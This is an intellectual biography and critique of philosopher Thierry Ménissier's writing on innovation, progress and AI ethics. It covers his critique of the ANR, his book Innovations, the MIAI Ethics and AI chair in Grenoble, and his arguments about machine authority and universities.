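Ménissier spoke at a conference on Jules Verne in Nantes in November 2012. His paper, *Les « sociétés innovantes », des utopies réalisées ?* (Ménissier, 2013), examines a call for projects on "innovative societies" that the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), a French public research funder, issued in 2010 and again in 2011. The call offered the humanities and social sciences considerable money to study how people adopt or refuse innovations and to anticipate large changes in society. Ménissier reads this as an attempt to enlist researchers in making novelty acceptable. He sees an unstated utopia behind the call, one whose members have already accepted change as a principle. He objects that innovations arise indirectly and that no state can order them in advance.

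He also doubts that new things are always as new as they look. He quotes the philosopher Michel Serres, who observed that a recent car combines parts and principles of very different ages, including a wheel from the Neolithic and a thermodynamic cycle almost two hundred years old. Only the car's assembly and styling are contemporary, and sometimes only its advertising.

The paper repeats some of the 2011 article, including its remarks on 1914 and the Enlightenment. But Ménissier is less confident in his conclusion. He now asks whether innovation can replace progress, or whether societies must recover the spirit of progress along with its driving force, the state. He fears that without moral and political criticism, the desire for improvement may remain a "transcendental illusion". He takes the term from Kant and explains it as a fiction that people cannot get beyond because it regulates their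 experience.

### A philosopher in a school of management

Ménissier also became a professor in these years. He had defended his HDR in 2008 and was still a maître de conférences when the *Klesis* article appeared in 2011. The heading of the Nantes paper gives his title as professor of philosophy at the Grenoble Institut de l'Innovation. He held that rank by June 2014, so he was probably promoted in 2012 or 2013. In 2019 he began directing the ethics and AI chair at MIAI, the Grenoble artificial intelligence institute, which lists him as professor of political philosophy at both the Institute of Philosophy and Grenoble IAE, the university's school of management (MIAI, 2025).

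At Grenoble IAE, Ménissier teaches future managers and designers. He names two master's courses, one in innovation management with a "regenerative" aim and one in the design of transitions. In Echosciences Grenoble's *Labo des possibles*, students on the innovation management course describe a mixture of social sciences, philosophy and project management, with much active learning. They were presenting their work for a project run by Promising, a teaching programme that the university had launched in November 2012. Canal-U's *Séminaire de lancement IDEFI PROMISING* (2012) includes a lecture by Michel Authier on why and how to innovate at a university. If, as Ménissier wrote in 2011, specialists in innovation need a discipline that takes a general view, criticises and judges values, philosophy has a clear enough role in such a course.

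He also ran a research seminar on the philosophy of technology. He and his team justified it in the Calenda announcement, *Séminaire « Philosophie des techniques »*, by citing the automation of production, the energy transition and the constant flow of innovations onto consumer markets.

### *Innovations*

Ménissier brought this work together in *Innovations* (Ménissier, 2021), subtitled "a philosophical inquiry". The geographer Baron (2022) reports that the book matured during an ANR programme on creativity and on opening up the disciplines to one another. Ménissier therefore had support from the agency whose call he had criticised. Ménissier acknowledges debts to François Dagognet, who wrote on technical objects, and to Robert Damien, who wrote on the state and its institutions.

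The book treats innovation as a "paradigm", a coherent way of thinking, rather than a collection of separate novelties. According to Baron, Ménissier sees it as joining techniques that promise efficiency, a social life that renews how people use them, and profit. He relies on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, for whom entrepreneurs unbalance and then rebalance the whole economy by combining resources in new ways, a process Schumpeter called creative destruction. This explains why capitalism needs innovation, but not why the rest of society should welcome it. Self-service tills, for example, do not improve a supermarket chain's social or ecological record, and probably do little for its customers. This example comes close to applying the two conditions of 2011.

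Ménissier finds innovation "anti-progressist". Droit explains that, in Ménissier's view, the decline of progress made disruption an absolute command because people had no other resource left. In Baron's account of the argument's politics, progressives wanted to reform or overturn the existing order and recognised that social classes have opposed interests. Public institutions, following companies, now speak of innovation in calmer language that hides this opposition. Ménissier thinks it is a delusion to hope that replacing progress with innovation will end conflict. The argument reflects his reading of Machiavelli, who also thought the wish for consensus a disease.

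Ménissier hardened his position most on this point. In 2011 he called the replacement of progress "logical, and perhaps normal", and treated the missing moral purpose as a gap that philosophers could fill. Now he holds that innovation in many respects belies the promises of progress, and that innovation's promoters push aside the politics that once gave technical change a purpose. He also says that innovation has a "wildness" (*sauvagerie*) that makes it interesting but hard to move beyond. The word recalls Lefort's "wild democracy", which Ménissier praised in 2006 for arising without permission.

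He became more pessimistic about digital technology as well. The "fifth power" he described in 2011 was meant to lie outside economic domination. According to Baron's summary, he argues in the book that contracts with service companies leave consumers owning nothing tangible, and that even their identity becomes diluted. He worries most about artificial intelligence, which he thinks impoverishes what people do with their hands and what they can imagine, and so reduces their ability to innovate.

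His ethics of innovation asks which novelties do good, which are acceptable, and on what conditions. His answer is partly political. Companies tend to divide society into those who produce innovations, such as start-ups, and those who receive them, such as local authorities and users. Ménissier wants citizens and their representatives to be able to choose or refuse an innovation, and he distinguishes putting something on the market from bringing it into use throughout society. He also advises innovators against trying to remove all resistance, because people who resist an innovation often reveal complications that its promoters have missed. This sensible advice reverses the aim he had attributed to the ANR's call, which was to find out why people refuse innovations in order to overcome their refusal.

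Ménissier still sees a good kind of innovation, the capacity to face and bear uncertainty. Following Cornelius Castoriadis, who argued that societies rest on shared imagination as well as on institutions, he asks researchers to examine the values built into new technologies instead of only measuring their spread or denouncing their effects. He fears, among other outcomes, an authoritarian democracy in which citizens accept general surveillance to escape uncertainty. He hopes instead for a society in which everyone can change the conditions of their own life. This society resembles the republic he described in 2006, which lasts because it can modify itself.

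Both reviewers admired the book but disagreed about how hard it is to read. Droit praises its breadth and its 25-page bibliography, but warns that it is dense and demands attention and some tenacity. Baron finds the style easy and clear, but thinks Ménissier does not fully escape a binary opposition between the "high-yield" innovation of industry and management and an open society that favours creativity. The criticism is fair, and the opposition seems to follow from the change in his views. In 2011 he could treat innovation as a single thing that lacked a purpose. Once he had concluded that its dominant form works against progress, he could stay hopeful about innovation only by setting another form against that one.

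## The Ethics and AI chair at Grenoble and the work since (2019 to 2026)

In September 2019 Ménissier began to direct a team. MIAI, the Multidisciplinary Institute in Artificial Intelligence, opened in Grenoble that year as one of the first four French institutes of its kind, which were created through a call for projects by the ANR. MIAI applies AI mainly to health and the environment, and it divides its research among chairs, each a programme with one scientific leader.

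*Chaire « Ethique et IA »*, MIAI's founding document of September 2019, names Ménissier as the project's *porteur*, the person who leads it and answers for it. It stresses his work in public ethics and his years of research on innovation with companies and public bodies. He therefore seems to have brought the project to MIAI himself instead of applying for an advertised post. The chair was planned for four years, from 2019 to 2023, but ran until December 2024.

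MIAI funded doctoral and postdoctoral contracts. The first went to the philosopher Tyler Reigeluth, who came from Brussels, and to Seddik Benlaksira, a doctoral student working on gender in online battle games. The chip maker STMicroelectronics and the company Comongo supported the chair. A representative of STMicroelectronics sat on the steering committee, which voted on how to spend the chair's resources. Companies could ask for an "ethical diagnosis" of their AI projects.

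In 2012 Ménissier had accused the ANR of enlisting researchers to make novelty acceptable, and this arrangement invites the same objection. The founders recognized the problem and distinguished their diagnoses from studies of "acceptability", saying they wanted AI to be both just and socially acceptable. In 2021 Ménissier presented this position at a forum run by the construction group Vinci, in a talk whose title called for an end to the "social acceptance" of technologies. But the diagnoses were not binding, so a firm that requested one could still ignore unwelcome findings.

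### How the chair worked

In his final report, *Bilan scientifique chaire éthique-IA MIAI UGA 2019-2024* (2025), Ménissier sets out three postulates. The first is that scholars in the humanities and social sciences need scientific and technical knowledge of AI, because philosophers cannot judge it from above. The second is that philosophy can assess AI well only by working with other disciplines. The third is that researchers of different generations find new subjects and new angles when they work together. The first two correct his 2011 programme, which left the judging to philosophers alone.

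About fifteen researchers took part, and most of their seminars belonged to four programmes. The programme on the concepts of computer ethics began in November 2021 and covered the field's common terms one at a time. Louis Devillaine, a doctoral student in sociology, spoke on explainability, Ménissier on fairness and Reigeluth on transparency. Ambre Davat asked whether "bias" is itself a technosolutionist concept, one that makes a social problem look like a technical fault. Maël Pégny placed opaque AI in the history of bureaucracy, as a way to make decisions impersonal without explicit rules. Giada Pistilli, of the AI company Hugging Face, discussed the ethics of language models on 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

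The programme on power used the French word *dispositif*, which Michel Foucault popularised as a term for the mixture of techniques, rules and institutions through which power operates. Topics in its eight sessions included recruitment software and a comparison of Chinese and Western surveillance. Speakers in the health programme included a cardiologist from the Grenoble hospital and researchers who design devices with patients. In the law programme, Serge Slama asked whether an AI could have rights, and Sophie Guicherd, a lawyer and member of the chair, explained the European Union's AI Act.

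Ménissier counts 48 events, 45 publications and 67 outreach activities, from public lectures to theatre projects. The founders had wanted the chair to become "the French centre" for AI ethics. There is less evidence that it did, since he lists only one joint activity with the other French AI institutes. He also lists seven doctoral theses. One student gave up, and none of the others had finished when the chair closed.

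The chair had only one industrial project, StorAIge, a European programme it joined in 2021 at STMicroelectronics' invitation. The project brought in €130,000, which paid for Devillaine's doctorate on how people in industry build the datasets that AI systems learn from. Other work on real devices, including a project on connected implants for patients with heart failure, had academic partners. Three applications totalling a further €557,000 were still awaiting a decision when Ménissier drew up the report.

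### Servitude and the Machiavellian moment

Ménissier's own writing on AI took up a classic question about obedience. In September 2020 he lectured in Brussels on whether Étienne de La Boétie's idea of voluntary servitude applies to an "algorithmic society". La Boétie asked why whole peoples obey a tyrant whose only strength comes from them. La Boétie blamed habit above all, and thought the tyrant would fall if people stopped serving him.

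Ménissier (2021), in *Vivre libre, quel projet dans la société algorithmique ?*, defines the algorithmic society as one in which people deal with one another over digital networks and act with the help of computation. He uses La Boétie to identify what weakens political freedom in such a society, then asks what a free life could be there. The comparison is apt in that users mostly adopt these tools voluntarily. La Boétie's remedy, refusal, is harder to apply and would have to be collective, because a person who leaves a network on their own loses contacts and services while the network continues without them.

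Another 2020 text applies the "Machiavellian moment" to the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI that the Université de Montréal published in 2018 after consulting citizens. Pocock used the phrase for the moment when a republic faces its own fragility and tries to survive events it cannot control. Ménissier knew the Declaration's circle well, and Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the Montreal philosopher who led the work on it, was one of the chair's first foreign partners. The parallel makes sense if AI takes the place of fortune and the Declaration is a community's attempt to master it by its own rules. It is weaker on enforcement, because the Declaration has no legal force, unlike the laws that came out of Rome's tumults.

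### The authority of machines

Ménissier makes his fullest argument about AI in *Confiance en l’intelligence artificielle et autorité des machines* (2021). He starts with people who book a journey through an app or ask a chatbot a question. They count on a machine to do what they want, but it is unclear whether this is trust. The sociologist Louis Quéré pointed out that trust in the full sense links two persons, and suspected that "trusting" an object is an abuse of language. Ménissier sees the same confusion in the guidelines for trustworthy AI that 52 experts prepared for the European Commission in 2019. The guidelines list robustness, a technical quality, alongside non-discrimination, a democratic value, and he thinks they reassure people more than they explain trust.

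He nevertheless thinks something new is happening, because designers no longer make these machines as neutral tools. They build interfaces meant to affect the user's feelings, and people come to treat the product as an assistant or a friend. Organisations also base more and more decisions on what algorithms calculate from large amounts of data. A reliable machine then has influence, and Ménissier asks when this influence becomes authority, by which he means the kind of power people dispute least.

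Ménissier distinguishes three senses of "authority". In the philosophical sense, a being has authority over itself if it can reflect and determine its own conduct. In the ethical sense, a person has authority over others who recognise an exemplary character. Machines have neither kind of authority. The third sense is political and comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* that a state can act as an artificial person because its subjects have authorised it. In Ménissier's view, users who let an expert system decide for them do something similar, authorising it without noticing to become the impersonal author of their actions. His examples include autopilots and "decentralised courts", which run on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) and whose rulings users accept as valid.

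Hobbes also wrote that authority, not truth, makes the law. Ménissier thinks expertise is now reversing this, since a decision looks legitimate when the data behind it are good. Companies and governments encourage the change by presenting technology "as if" it were a credible public person. He borrows the phrase from the philosopher Hans Vaihinger, who studied fictions that people know to be false but adopt because they are useful. Ménissier uses a political concept to show a role he thinks machines already play, without recommending that anyone give them political power.

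The use of Hobbes is ingenious but has a problem. In *Leviathan* the subjects are the authors and the sovereign is the actor who performs in their name, so they own whatever he does. Hobbes adds that inanimate things cannot be authors. If users authorise a machine in his sense, they remain responsible for its acts. Ménissier fears nearly the opposite, a crisis of agency in which people no longer see themselves as the origin of what they do. Algorithms find correlations faster than people can, and he thinks their help may come to hinder spontaneous choice.

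Stanley Milgram's experiments fit this fear better. At Yale in the early 1960s, Milgram had an experimenter order volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The volunteers did not know the shocks were fake, and in the best-known version 26 out of 40 went on to give the strongest one. Milgram explained this by an "agentic state", in which people accept another's control, see themselves as instruments and no longer feel responsible. Ménissier asks whether expert machines can put people in the same state.

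He outlines a set of experiments to find out. Participants would have to choose between conflicting advice from a human and an AI. Some would be ordinary people, and others would be experts, judges or officials, who normally embody authority themselves. The decisions would range from those that require only calculation, such as an investment, to emotional ones, such as choosing a treatment for a relative. In one case, a building is on fire, and a reliable AI tells the occupant to leave by the window while a firefighter gives advice through the door. In some trials, participants would not know which advice came from the AI, so that a preference for humans could not influence them.

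These are proposals, and Ménissier reports no results. They would measure something different from what Milgram measured. Milgram's volunteers went against their conscience to obey orders that they believed were hurting another man, whereas Ménissier's participants would mostly be looking for the best advice. Someone who follows the more accurate adviser may be using good judgement. The blind trials have another problem, because people cannot defer to a machine if they don't know that the advice comes from one. Ménissier concedes that hiding the source would make conflicts of loyalty harder to see. A test closer to Milgram's would have the machine give an order that the participant has good reason to refuse.

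Some of the research he cites also complicates his thesis. According to this research, people expect benefits from automated decisions but are seldom aware of them, and when they are aware, they tend not to accept them. If so, much of the influence of machines depends on their going unnoticed, whereas Milgram's experimenter stood in the room in a laboratory coat. The hypothesis is still worth testing, but habit may explain more than authority does, as La Boétie would have expected.

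### Four ethics of AI

Ménissier had meanwhile been trying to clarify what people mean by the ethics of AI. He opened one of his first lectures as head of the chair, *Quelle éthique pour l'IA ?* (2019), with García Márquez's line about a world so recent that many things still had no name. By October 2021 he was distinguishing four kinds of ethics. In a talk that month, Ménissier (2021) said all four should work together when employers use AI to choose staff.

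Ménissier describes the four ethics of AI most fully in *Les quatre éthiques de l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), where he treats them as different forms of discourse. Computer ethics deals with the values that should govern the writing of code. Robotic or artificial ethics concerns artificial agents, and algorithmic ethics seems to be what he elsewhere calls digital ethics. The fourth is the ethics of uses. In slides for a talk to university staff, Ménissier (2024) assigns it to philosophers, citizens and public authorities, who should examine what AI systems mean in a society and involve the people concerned in designing them.

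The classification explains why people debating AI ethics are so often addressing different questions. An engineer who makes a recruitment program explainable has met a demand of computer ethics, but has not asked whether an employer should use it at all. Ménissier also observes that utilitarian reasoning, which weighs good and bad consequences, dominates the field without anyone saying so, and he wants other kinds of moral reasoning used alongside it. MIAI's poster *The Ethics & AI Chair* (2022) had already stated the chair's aim of bringing the four kinds of ethics closer together. Collaboration alone does not settle what to do when they conflict, for instance when a fair and transparent program serves a use that citizens reject.

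Ménissier himself preferred to focus on how AI is used and the resources it consumes. In a 2022 article on the "submerged part of the AI-ceberg", he and the computer scientists Romain Couillet and Denis Trystram wrote about AI's energy consumption. In 2024 he and Trystram asked in *The Conversation* whether AI can really be frugal. He also edited an issue of the journal *Quaderni* on AI "between reason and magic". In his introduction, *L'IA, entre raison et magie* (2022), he warns that AI's effectiveness is not an explanation of it, and that much about how people and machines interact remains obscure.

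### Democracy and loss of control

The 2021 article ended with a political question: if people find algorithmic expertise more convincing than human authority, how can they tell legitimate public authority, which comes from human will, from the authority of a machine? Ménissier returned to democracy in April 2024 with a lecture, "The algorithmic capture of democracy", at an international conference on digital democracy in Nice. According to Calenda's *La démocratie numérique* (2024), the organisers were concerned that AI, still lightly regulated, is changing political communication and citizens' participation. The word "capture" goes further than "authority", because it suggests that democratic institutions can keep their form while something else makes the decisions. This follows from the 2021 argument if officials defer to machines as readily as consumers do.

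In an article in *Libération* that August, he and the management scholar Marius Bertolucci called on the next French government to create a ministry of artificial intelligence. A ministry would put someone answerable to parliament in charge of AI. It would not by itself end the deference he describes, because ministers and civil servants use expert systems too.

The 2021 article does not discuss catastrophic risk. Ménissier fears that people will lose control by ceasing to exercise their own judgement, whereas researchers who worry about losing control of AI often imagine a system that pursues its own aims against human wishes. He denies that present machines are subjects. The chair's seminars gave some attention to longer-term questions. In March 2023 Jérémy Perret, who holds a doctorate in AI, spoke in the programme on power about anticipating AI's impact "beyond immediate issues".

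### After the chair

Ménissier names no successor in the final report. He and five younger colleagues from the chair planned a public course for spring 2025, *La société face au défi de l'IA* ("Society facing the challenge of AI"), with six two-hour sessions at the municipal library in central Grenoble. In November 2025 Hermann published *Vocabulaire critique de l'intelligence artificielle*, which he edited. He had used the vocabulary format for Machiavelli in 2002, and the chair's seminar on computer ethics had also covered its subject concept by concept.

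Ménissier gave two talks on AI in June 2026. Sorbonne Université (2025) announced the first as part of an online seminar, and its title is a question about what AI lacks in order to be political. He had given part of an answer in 2021, in writing about "smart cities", which use sensors to regulate the flow of traffic, water and energy. Their designers, he wrote, had made them efficient but left out civic responsibility, fairness and citizens' participation in deciding their own future.

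The second talk, in Toulouse, was about universities and generative AI. Ménissier identified several dangers, beginning with "cognitive delegation", the habit of leaving one's thinking to a machine. He returned to Milgram and the authority of machines, and added a danger that had been less visible in 2021. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as talk that is indifferent to whether it is true, and Ménissier calls the present the age of the "bullshit machine". The worry about authority is that people follow machines because they are reliable, whereas a bullshit machine sounds convincing whether or not it is right. Together the two worries make a stronger case, because students who got used to deferring to reliable answers would be badly prepared for unreliable ones.

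Much of the talk is about living things. Ménissier suggests that the philosophical revolution of the age is ethology, the study of animal behaviour, rather than quantum physics or AI. He draws on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who described how even a tick lives in its own world, made up of the few signals that matter to it. Octopuses and plants have their own ways of responding to their surroundings, and human intelligence takes several forms, from calculation to a craftsman's feel for materials. A machine that calculates well therefore competes with only part of human intelligence. The catastrophes the talk mentions are climatic. Ménissier thinks that technology once solved natural and social problems but has now become part of them.

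His title, "accepting the conflict of intelligences", adapts Kant's *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798). Kant argued there that the philosophy faculty must be free to contest what the faculties of theology, law and medicine teach under government authority. Ménissier wants universities to accept a similar conflict between kinds of intelligence and to rebuild judgement through it. He recommends that students practise improvisation, learning through the body, and abduction, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for forming a new hypothesis to explain a surprising fact. This advice would hold even if machines were good at forming hypotheses, because students who always let a machine form them would lose the practice they need to judge its answers. He gives universities less help with how to examine students who have such a machine at hand.
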